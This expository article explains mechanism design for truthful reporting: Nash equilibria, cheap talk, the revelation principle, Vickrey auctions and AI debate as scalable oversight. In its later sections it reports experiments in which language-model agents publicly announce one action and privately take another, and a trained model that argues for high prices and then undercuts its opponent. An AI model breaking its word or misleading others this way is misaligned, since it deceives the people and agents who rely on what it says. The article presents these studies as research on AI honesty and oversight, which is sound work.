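# Designing incentives so that agents in debates and dialogue games report truthfully

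## The game being played and the conversation about it

Game theorists usually start from a set of rules and rewards and work out how self-interested agents, whether people or computer programs, will behave under them. Mechanism designers work in the other direction, starting from the behavior they want and looking for rules and rewards that would produce it. They often want information that only the agents have. A bidder knows what a painting is worth to her, and an AI system may know more about a question than the person asking it. If the designer asks such agents to discuss the matter, and what they say affects what they get, then the discussion is itself a game, and the designer must set its rewards so that agents do best by being honest.

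*On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2016) uses a small example that contains most of the difficulty. A husband and wife are planning a dinner party. He will buy either meat or fish, and she will buy either red or white wine. How well each does depends on both purchases. In the table, the husband's number comes first.

| | Wife buys red | Wife buys white |
|---|---|---|
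| **Husband buys meat** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Husband buys fish** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is a game in the technical sense. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a game as a set of players, a set of possible actions for each player, and each player's ranking of all the combinations of actions. The numbers in the table, called payoffs, represent these rankings. Both players prefer a matching meal to a clashing one, but he prefers the meat dinner and she prefers the fish dinner.

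A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Meat with red wine is an equilibrium because the husband's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if he switched to fish, and the wife's would fall from 1 to 0 if she switched to white. Fish with white wine is the other equilibrium.

Anyone who can see the whole payoff table can easily find both equilibria. The couple can't, because Fan and Toni make the payoffs private. Each spouse knows what the other might buy but sees only their own payoffs. The husband can therefore check only half of the condition for meat and red wine to be an equilibrium. He knows that if his wife buys red wine, he would be worse off buying fish, but he has to ask her whether she would rather have white wine with the meat. She likewise has to ask him about his preferences.

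Two more terms come up constantly, and people easily confuse them. A dominant strategy does at least as well for an agent as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. A jointly best pair is a pair of moves that gives both agents their highest payoff. With π₁ and π₂ for the two agents' payoffs, the pair (a\*, b\*) is jointly best if

π₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ π₁(a, b) and π₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ π₂(a, b) for every pair (a, b).

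For a Nash equilibrium the comparison is narrower, since each agent varies only their own move:

π₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ π₁(a, b\*) for every a, and π₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ π₂(a\*, b) for every b.

A jointly best pair is always an equilibrium, but many equilibria are not jointly best. The dinner party has two equilibria and no jointly best pair, because the husband and wife get their highest payoff, 2, in different cells. It has no dominant strategies either. The husband does better buying meat if his wife buys red wine, and fish if she buys white.

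A game can have dominant strategies without a jointly best pair, or a jointly best pair without dominant strategies. Osborne's survey has an example of each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to stay quiet or inform on the other. If the other stays quiet, a suspect gets 3 by informing and 2 by staying quiet. If the other informs, a suspect gets 1 by informing and 0 by staying quiet. Informing is therefore dominant, but no pair is jointly best, because a suspect gets the top payoff of 3 only when the other gets 0. In another of Osborne's games, the players get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Choosing C together is jointly best, but C is not dominant, because a player who expects the other to choose B does better by choosing B.

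Fan and Toni call a jointly best pair a "dominant solution". The term does not mean a pair of dominant strategies, which the University of Chicago's *Game Theory Key Terms* calls a dominant strategy equilibrium. Fan and Toni acknowledge in a footnote that they overload the word. The nearest standard term is probably "common interests", which Aumann and Sorin use in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989) for games where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other. Their definition is slightly stricter, since Fan and Toni allow ties.

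### Three layers

In Fan and Toni's sample conversation, the husband proposes meat and red wine, assumes his wife is happy with it, and asks her to speak up if not. She answers that it would be a bad choice if he preferred fish with the red wine, but he doesn't. He asks whether she would prefer white wine with the meat, and she wouldn't. With no objections left, they conclude that meat and red wine is an equilibrium.

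The formal version works the same way. An agent makes a claim about one pair of moves, called the claim pair, such as that the pair is an equilibrium. The claim is treated as an assumption until an agent states a preference that defeats it. The dialogue succeeds if the claim is undefeated when neither agent has anything to add.

Fan and Toni describe their construction as having layers, and it helps to distinguish three of them from here on. The bottom layer is the underlying game, the shopping, in which agents get payoffs. The middle layer is the statements the agents exchange about that game. The top layer is the dialogue game, in which the moves are those statements, the outcome is the dialogue's conclusion, and each agent's utility depends on that outcome.

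The couple bring their information from the shopping into the conversation, but their payoffs can differ between the two. The designer can choose whether the husband's payoff for a conversation that ends in "meat and red" equals his payoff from eating meat with red wine. Fan and Toni, for instance, give each agent a fixed honesty reward when the dialogue rejects the claim pair, and this reward is not part of the payoffs from the meal.

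The designer needs this freedom because the rules of the conversation do not prevent agents from lying. Fan and Toni's rules specify the form a statement must take, and a made-up preference can take the same form as a real one.

### Lying and withholding

An honest agent in a dialogue says nothing false and discloses everything it knows that bears on the claim. The dinner party example shows why a designer needs both.

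Suppose the couple are testing whether meat and red wine is jointly best. It isn't, because the wife would get 1 from it and 2 from fish and white wine, but only she knows that. If she keeps quiet, the claim stands, and the dialogue reaches a false conclusion although neither of them has said anything untrue. Now suppose they are testing whether fish and white wine is an equilibrium, which it is. The husband could defeat this claim by falsely saying that he would rather have meat with the white wine, although he would get 0 from that instead of 1.

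In these dialogues, agents can talk about payoffs only by objecting to a claim, so lying can only get a claim rejected, while staying silent can only let one stand. A reward scheme that stopped every lie would therefore still let false claims through when agents withheld their objections.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether withholding information counts as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This definition rules out lies of omission because a lie requires a statement. Others object that deliberately withholding information in order to deceive is also lying. One of the encyclopedia's examples falls in between. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino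 this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied in the traditional sense, but she has deceived John, and *Lying and Omissions* (2018), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, makes the general point that half-truths can mislead as badly as outright lies. The designer of a dialogue does not have to settle whether Mary lied. She knew something relevant to the question and withheld it, so she fails the second part of honesty either way.

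A fully honest speaker has to disclose only what is relevant to the claim. In the sample conversation, the wife never reveals that the meat dinner is worth 1 to her or that she would get 2 from the fish, but she is still fully honest. The only thing about her tastes that matters to the claim is whether she would rather have white wine with the meat, and she has answered that. Under the traditional definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The difference between belief and truth doesn't matter for the couple, since people in this model know their own payoffs exactly. But an agent discussing a question of fact can be sincere and wrong, so incentives can at best get it to report what it believes.

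### The same structure in AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a dialogue game for training AI systems. People can train a model by rewarding good answers as long as they can tell which answers are good, but for hard enough questions they can't. Researchers now call this the problem of scalable oversight. In the proposed game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the debaters' training reward depends on that choice. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without holding a debate.

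The running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge is ready to side with Bob because Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. At each step, a relevant fact that the judge had forgotten or never known changes the decision. Neither debater needs to have said anything false. Alice's point about the passport is misleading until someone mentions the expedited service, and in a debate her opponent does so.

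The three layers also apply here. The question corresponds to the underlying matter, the transcript to the exchange of statements, and the training reward to the utility. There are also differences, some of which help the designer.

The debaters have no stake in the vacation. Alice isn't going to Alaska, so she has nothing to gain from the choice itself, and the designer decides everything she is rewarded for. Information is also distributed differently. At the dinner party, each spouse knows something the other doesn't, and the wife can't contradict her husband about his own tastes. In a debate, the two sides usually know much the same things and the judge knows less, so a debater who lies or leaves something out faces an opponent who can expose it. Debate has the disadvantage that its outcome depends on a judge, who can be fooled, whereas the outcome of the couple's dialogue follows mechanically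 from what they said.

Experimenters can make the debaters know more than the judge in two ways: by giving them a text that the judge can't see, or by using debaters that are more capable than the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, took the second approach. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople have heard of, such as mirror life. The judges were people without expertise in the area or, in other runs, weaker language models.

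That experiment involved no training, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is training in which an AI judge, rather than a person, supplies the reward). A single model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argues that the solution is wrong. Each role has private reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge can read, followed by a visible statement. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed throughout, reads the visible statements and votes, and its votes set both rewards. The researchers chose mathematics so that they could look up the right answers afterwards and measure how often the judge was right. They kept those answers out of the debate training because the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

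"Utility" means something slightly different for a model in training than for a person in conversation. A person can think about a reward before deciding what to say, whereas training only makes whatever earned more reward more likely next time. A proof that honesty is the best strategy therefore does not guarantee that training will lead the model to it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats teaching a model to answer correctly and checking that it does so as separate tasks, and argues that any study of scalable oversight should be built around learning.

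### The design problem

For both the couple and the debaters, the task is to choose rules and utilities for the dialogue game that make honesty each agent's best strategy.

Honesty can be an agent's best strategy in a weak or a strong sense. If it is only part of a Nash equilibrium, it is best as long as the others play their equilibrium strategies too, and an agent who doubts that they will may have reason to do something else. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, so an agent for whom honesty is dominant doesn't need to predict their behavior. Fan and Toni aim for dominance. So do Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), whose *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents rules for AI debate under which following the protocol honestly is dominant for both sides. Earlier rules for the same class of problems guaranteed only that if one debater, Alice, used a dishonest strategy, the other,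 Bob, had some winning reply, which could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues also expect dominance to make training more stable.

The simplest design adds no utilities and leaves each agent with its payoffs from the underlying game. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2017) tested this with people in a laboratory in *Transparency is Overrated*, using a game similar to the dinner party. Two players each choose X or Y and get nothing unless they match. One player prefers to match on X and the other on Y. Each gets 1 from matching on their preferred option and either 0.65 (low) or 0.9 (high) from matching on the other, and only they know which. Before choosing, players could send a message saying whether their value was low or high. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they were free to send and nobody could check them.

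When both players could send a message, game theory predicted honesty, at least for these numbers, because there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and expect about 0.67 each, compared with 0.456 without messages. Participants mostly told the truth. When only one player could send a message, the theory predicted that truthful messages would not guide play. A sender who admits that the less-liked match is worth 0.9 to her is telling her partner that she won't lose much by giving way, so she would do better to claim 0.65. Senders mostly told the truth anyway, their partners acted on it, and average earnings were higher than with messages in both directions. The senders' payoffs don't explain this honesty, which Cabrales and colleagues attribute to a norm of truth-telling, probably helped by repetition, since nobody was on the losing side every time.

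## Why an agent's own payoffs do not make it honest

Agents who cared only about their payoffs would have been less honest than the senders in that experiment, and the dinner party shows why.

Suppose the couple buy the dinner pair that the dialogue accepts and get its payoffs. If the dialogue rejects the pair, they have no agreement and both get 0. Take again the claim that meat and red wine is jointly best, which only the wife can refute. In Fan and Toni's version of this dialogue, she discloses that she prefers fish and white wine, and the claim fails. But under these rewards she gets 0 for disclosing this preference and 1 for keeping quiet.

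The husband has the same problem when the claim is that fish and white wine is jointly best. He gets 1 if he hides his preference for meat and red wine, and 0 if he discloses it. For the two clashing meals, both spouses get 0 whatever they say. So if the couple test all four pairs and each spouse maximises their own payoff, both matching meals will pass as jointly best, although the game has no jointly best pair. Fan and Toni prove that honesty is not dominant if a rejection gives an agent less than its second-highest payoff, which is 1 for each spouse here, and they add an honesty reward to make up the difference.

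The same payoffs do less harm if the couple ask only whether a pair is an equilibrium. Meat and red wine is one, and both spouses prefer it to no agreement, so neither has a reason to invent an objection. But if they would discuss another meal after a rejection, a wife who expects them to settle on fish and white wine can raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by falsely saying that she would rather have white wine with the meat. The couple's own payoffs can therefore reward withholding or lying, depending on what happens after a rejection.

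### What a listener can believe

In the couple's dialogue, the rules turn statements into an outcome whether or not anyone believes them, whereas in ordinary conversation the listener decides what to do and can allow for the speaker's motives. The theory of cheap talk is about how much such a listener can learn from what the speaker says.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, choosing between two jobs for Sally, one of them demanding. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. The table gives Sally's payoff first. Its last two rows show different versions of the example, one in which a low-ability Sally would struggle in the demanding job and one in which she wants it anyway, perhaps because it pays more.

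| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability, would struggle** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Low ability, wants the job anyway** | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the first version, Sally has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her. In the second, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco then does best to offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. A Sally who really has high ability gets 0 instead of 2, even though she tells the truth, because Rayco can't distinguish her from someone who is lying.

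Most cases lie between these two. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), a sender observes a number t and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action a. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the standard textbook case, in which t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match t and loses (t − a)². The sender wants the action to be higher than t by a fixed amount b, called the bias, and loses (t + b − a)².

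Take a bias of 0.1. The receiver can't take precise reports at face value, because a sender who had observed 0.5 would report 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from every report doesn't help, because the sender would then report 0.7. But vaguer messages can work. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at t₁. After "low" the receiver chooses the middle of the low range, t₁/2, and after "high" the middle of the high range, (1 + t₁)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must like both actions equally, so the action she wants, t₁ + b, has to be halfway between them:

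t₁ + b = ½ [t₁/2 + (1 + t₁)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who has observed 0.25 wants an action of 0.35. She would exaggerate slightly if she could, but saying "high" would produce 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so she truthfully says "low".

With more messages, the same reasoning makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. At a bias of 0.1, the second and third of three ranges would have to be 0.4 and 0.8 longer than the first. Those differences already add up to more than 1, so at most two messages can carry information. Three messages require a bias below 1/12, while a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two are impossible, so messages convey no information. Sobel and Crawford showed that equilibrium messages always divide the possibilities into ranges, under more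 general assumptions about what the two sides want. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

The sender loses from this vagueness too. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, the receiver's average loss is about 0.031 and the sender's about 0.041. If the sender could commit in advance to reporting t exactly, both would do better, with losses of 0 and 0.01. But once she has seen t, her payoffs give her a reason to distort her report. A designer could therefore help both of them by changing the sender's rewards.

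When a speaker and a listener have completely opposed interests, talk can't help either of them. The listener can always ignore the messages, and the speaker can always choose them at random, regardless of what she knows, so neither can end up worse off than without talk. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can gain. In AI debate, the debaters oppose each other, but the judge who listens to them wants the right answer. The result therefore doesn't apply directly unless a debater has its own stake in misleading the judge.

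If the speaker and listener have the same interests, the speaker reveals everything in one equilibrium. In another, she talks at random and the listener ignores her, because neither can gain by changing alone. Farrell and Rabin consider this second equilibrium absurd for people who share a language. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for Sally and Rayco, but it makes her honesty depend on how Rayco responds. If Rayco took "high" to mean "low", telling the truth would get her the wrong job. So even when payoffs are perfectly aligned, honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

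In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task and she gets 2. If she misleads Rayco into choosing the wrong task, she gets only 1. But if she says nothing, Rayco does best to hire her as a manager who will choose the task herself, and she gets 3. So she does better by keeping quiet than by lying or telling the truth, like the wife at the dinner party. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task, but only if Rayco interprets every remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin don't expect real people to behave that way.

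### Promises

Agents also make statements about what they will do, and Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to these. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to stay quiet in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests, because each suspect does better by informing whatever the other does, and wants the other to stay quiet whether or not the promise is true.

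Robert Aumann objects in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits, and catching a stag takes both of them.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

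Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she will keep it. But suppose Artemis doubts that Calliope will believe her and plans to hunt rabbits. She would still like Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise either way, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Hunting stag gives Calliope a higher average payoff only if the chance that Artemis will do so too is above 7/8.

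Both hunters in the stag hunt do best when both hunt stag, so they agree on the outcome they want. But each prefers the other to hunt stag whatever she does herself. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating. They compare the hunters to two competing firms that invite each other to restrict output. Each firm would want the other to accept even if it planned to cheat, yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, and experiments suggest that they help firms collude.

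An experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, produced results closer to Aumann's view. Agreements to play an equilibrium were fragile when players had a strict preference about what their opponent did. Even when communication was informative, it did not always lead players to the equilibrium that was better for both.

At the dinner party, promises pass both tests but can still fail. If the husband says he is buying meat, he wants his wife to believe him only if it's true, and he will buy meat if she believes him. The same is true when she says she is buying white wine. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game with these payoffs and point out that two such announcements, though each is credible by itself, cancel each other and leave the players with no plan.

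### Misinforming one's own agent

People sometimes do better by misleading even software that works for them. In Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, each user enters some private numbers, such as a firm's costs, into a program that then plays a game repeatedly against other users' programs. The programs minimize regret, so over time each does about as well as it could have done with the best fixed move, judged by the numbers its user entered. The users are playing a higher-level game in which their moves are the numbers they report. They receive their true payoffs from the programs' play, with nothing added to encourage honesty.

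A user may gain by misreporting their payoffs to their own program. The program optimizes for whatever payoffs it is given, and the other programs adapt to how it plays. Kolumbus and Nisan give the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make.

| Costs reported to the programs | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's true profit |
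|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 |

If firm 1 understates its cost, its program produces more than it would at the true cost. Firm 2's program responds by producing less, so firm 1 earns more than if it had told the truth. Without that response, the extra output would reduce firm 1's profit. Firm 2 has the same incentive. In the equilibrium of the reporting game, both claim a cost of 2/5, and each earns less than if both had told the truth.

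Misreporting doesn't always hurt both sides. In a variant of matching pennies, one player raises her payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by understating one of her numbers while the other player is truthful. When both misreport in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been truthful. In a third game, one player has a dominant strategy that earns him 2. If he overstates the value of a different outcome, his program sometimes plays the inferior move, the other program adapts, and his true average payoff can rise toward 3.5. If the other player also misreports, both can still end up better off than if both had been truthful.

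So even a dominant strategy in the underlying game doesn't guarantee that players will report honestly about the game. For the two firms, mutual honesty is an equilibrium only if both have zero costs or at least one would produce nothing when both were honest. Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar problem in repeated auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in such an auction do best to bid what the item is worth to them, but people who have learning programs bid for them can gain by giving the programs false values.

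### Language models playing for their own payoffs

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether language models keep their word in games where announcements are cheap talk. Five agents played each game for ten rounds, with prompts telling them to maximize their own payout. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, saw all the announcements, and then privately chose what to do. At the end of each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The table gives the percentage of decisions that broke the agent's own announcement when all five agents were the same model, based on 20 runs of each game.

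| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a restaurant bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| A bar is fun only if under half the agents go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Fishermen share a lake that can collapse | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| One agent must volunteer or all who didn't lose | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Agents pay into a shared pool | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

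Some of these results fit the theory well. In the restaurant game, the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which she pays only 1.2. She therefore gains 3.8 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The GPT agents almost always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the effort game, a false promise of high effort gains an agent nothing, because its own low effort would set the reward for everyone. GPT and Claude agents both broke fewer announcements there than in any other game. The Claude agents kept every one and earned the highest possible payoff of 5.

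In the restaurant game, Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 each on average. They broke their word about as often as the GPT agents did, but in a way that benefited the others and went against their own incentives. The percentages in the table therefore measure how often agents' actions differed from their words, and only some of those differences were attempts to exploit anyone.

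In many of these games, agents that broke their announcements had usually written in their private plans that they would. GPT had done so for nearly all of its broken announcements in the restaurant game, but for only 4.5% of them in the volunteering game. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice. The planning prompt also has agents state separately what they will do and what they will say, which may suggest to them that the two can differ.

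Some models became more honest with experience, but not necessarily more cooperative. In the first round of the restaurant game, every Claude agent broke its announcement. In the second, only 6% did, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Their average payoff stayed close to 2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish but now mostly announced it truthfully. In the shared-pool game, GPT's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, while its payoff settled at about what agents get when nobody contributes. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%, but its payoff rose from 5 to about 6.

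Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT agents averaged 0.82 when it announced first, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 against their 2.62. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. They conclude that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. But when two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, the Llama agents did better, averaging 4.38 against about 1.53.

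These models had finished their training before they played. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) instead trained a small Llama model to talk and play against a fixed copy of itself. In the simplest version, the only reward was the game's final payoff, which training used to adjust the model's private reasoning, messages and moves. The players talked before the first game, rock-paper-scissors, in which the trained model was not allowed to play paper. Training on the payoff alone raised its share of wins from 17.3% to 41.7%.

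That improvement doesn't show that the model learned to deceive. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues also measured its influence over its opponent by calculating how much a perfect player could win against the opponent's likely moves. This figure fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.15, when they trained the model only on its payoffs. It rose to 1.50 only when they rewarded influence directly, which also raised the share of wins to 56.1%. Their main experiments combined the influence reward with a small reward for natural-sounding speech.

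In one of those experiments, two firms set prices over several rounds, and the firm with the lower price got all the customers. The most successful model learned to argue for high prices and then undercut its opponent. In a sample conversation about face cream that costs $70 to make, it called $145 "a reasonable price" and then charged $124, while its opponent charged $145. Under the game's rules, that earned it $47,520, compared with about $29,060 if it had also charged $145 and split the market. The influence reward may have helped the model find this strategy, but the game's own payoff was enough to make it profitable. The opponent never learned to distrust the model's claims, so the model could keep using the strategy.

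## The general problem of making truth the best report

No one chose the agents' rewards in these games with honesty in mind. Mechanism design, the theory of how to choose rewards that encourage honesty, began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described markets and other institutions as systems in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he asked when people would have a reason to send true messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) surveys the work that followed.

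An agent's type is whatever it privately knows that bears on the decision, such as what a painting is worth to a bidder. A social choice function f gives the outcome the designer wants for each combination of types. She can't see the types, so she can't apply f herself. She announces a mechanism, which consists of the messages each agent may send and an outcome rule g that assigns an outcome, including any payments, to each combination of messages. Each agent then chooses a strategy, which specifies a message for each type it might have. The mechanism implements f if these strategies lead to the outcome f(t) for every combination of types t.

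The strategies may be dominant or only form an equilibrium. Because agents don't know one another's types, an equilibrium strategy only has to be best on average, given the agent's beliefs about those types.

### The revelation principle

A mechanism's messages could be bids, votes or long arguments, but by the revelation principle the designer need only consider direct mechanisms, in which agents report their types. Whatever outcomes a mechanism produces in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully.

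*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives the example of a seller whose object is worth either $0 or $80 to her, and a buyer to whom it is worth either $20 or $100. Each thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, has them trade at the price halfway between. If the object is worth $0 to the seller and she reports this, she sells at $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. If she claims $80 instead, she sells only when the buyer's value is $100, but at a price of $90. Her average profit is then $45, so she lies.

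In one equilibrium, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so they trade at $90 if the buyer's value is $100 and otherwise don't trade. Suppose a different mediator asks for both values, ignores the seller's answer, and imposes the same terms. The outcomes are unchanged, but the seller no longer has a reason to lie, because the mediator already treats her as if she had claimed $80.

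The general proof uses the same trick. Given any mechanism and an equilibrium in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t), we can construct a direct mechanism that takes a reported type t′, works out the message m(t′), and applies the original outcome rule to it. An agent of type t that reports t′ gets what it would have got by sending m(t′) in the original mechanism. Since sending m(t) is at least as good for that agent as sending m(t′) in the original equilibrium, reporting t is at least as good as reporting t′ in the direct mechanism.

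Honesty is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism if the original strategies were dominant, but only an equilibrium if they were only an equilibrium. In the second case, Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, an agent might still gain by lying if it knew what the others had reported.

### What the principle does not provide

The revelation principle is often most useful for proving that a goal is out of reach, because a designer who has checked all the honest direct mechanisms has in effect checked every mechanism. In Myerson's example, the mediator would like the pair to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, but the best honest plan falls short of this. Under that plan, a seller who values the item at $0 and a buyer who values it at $100 trade at $50. If only one of them is that eager to trade, they trade with probability 5/6, at the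 reluctant trader's value. An eager trader then expects to gain $33.33 whether they report honestly or lie. With probability 1/12, a worthwhile trade fails to happen, and no other bargaining procedure, honest or not, can lower that figure.

This plan also requires the traders to speak to the mediator separately. If an eager seller heard the buyer report a value of $100 before she reported her own, honesty would earn her $50 and lying would earn her $66.67 on average. Agents in a dialogue hear one another, so a reward scheme that makes honesty best only on average may fail to keep them honest.

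The revelation principle also does not guarantee that agents will play the honest equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, constructs a game in which two agents each have type 0 or 1 and report one of the two numbers. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. The game has one equilibrium in which both agents are honest and another in which both lie. Whitmeyer proves that a designer can safely restrict herself to honest direct mechanisms in every environment only if she assumes that agents will play whichever equilibrium she likes best. Payments can remove the need for this assumption when the agents' types are independent and each agent cares only about its own type. The designer can add payments that average zero for an agent when the others are honest, but that eliminate every equilibrium in which some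 agents lie.

The proof also assumes that the designer keeps to her rules after she hears the reports. The second mediator in Myerson's example promises to ignore the seller's answer. If the seller admits to a value of $0 and the mediator instead uses that answer to propose $10, the seller will wish she had said $80 and will say so next time. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) develops a modified revelation principle for designers who can commit to their rules only for a short time.

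### Why the second-price auction works

Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, so she would gain nothing by bidding 100 and has to guess how much less to bid. With N bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, in equilibrium everyone bids (N − 1)/N of their value, or half when there are two bidders.

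Under the second-price rule that Kolumbus and Nisan's bidders faced, a bidder does not have to guess what others will bid. William Vickrey proposed the rule in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The table gives the bidder's profit from an honest bid of 100, a low bid of 80 and a high bid of 120.

| Highest rival bid | Bids 80 | Bids 100 | Bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
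| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest bid is at least as good as the others in every row, so the bidder doesn't need to know which row she is in. Her bid decides whether she wins, but it doesn't affect what she pays if she wins. Bidding too little can therefore only make her lose auctions she would have been glad to win, and bidding too much can only make her win auctions she would rather have lost.

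That separation is not enough by itself. If the winner paid the third-highest bid, she would still have no influence over the price, yet Vickrey showed that bidders would bid more than their values. Suppose the rival bids are 110 and 60. By bidding 120, our bidder would win and pay 60, for a profit of 40, whereas an honest bid of 100 would lose. If the rivals bid 115 and 110, the same bid of 120 would cost her 10, so her best bid would depend on her guess about the others. The second-price rule works because the price is the bid she has to beat, so she wins only when her own bid is above the price.

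Vickrey also saw that the auction depends on trust in the seller, who could submit a fake bid just below the highest one. He suggested having a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids. In an example from *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), the winner should pay 5 but the seller charges 9, and the winner can't object because the other bidder might really have bid 9. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) explains that bidders who expect this should bid as they would if the winner paid her own bid. They then have no incentive to bid honestly, even though the auction's stated rules reward it.

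### Payments for other decisions

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to decisions of almost any kind in the early 1970s. Agents report how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the designer chooses the outcome x with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment of agent i = (highest total the others could have had without i) − (total the others get from x).

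An agent's utility is its own value for x minus this payment. Rearranged, that is

(i's true value for x + the others' reported value for x) − (highest total the others could have had without i).

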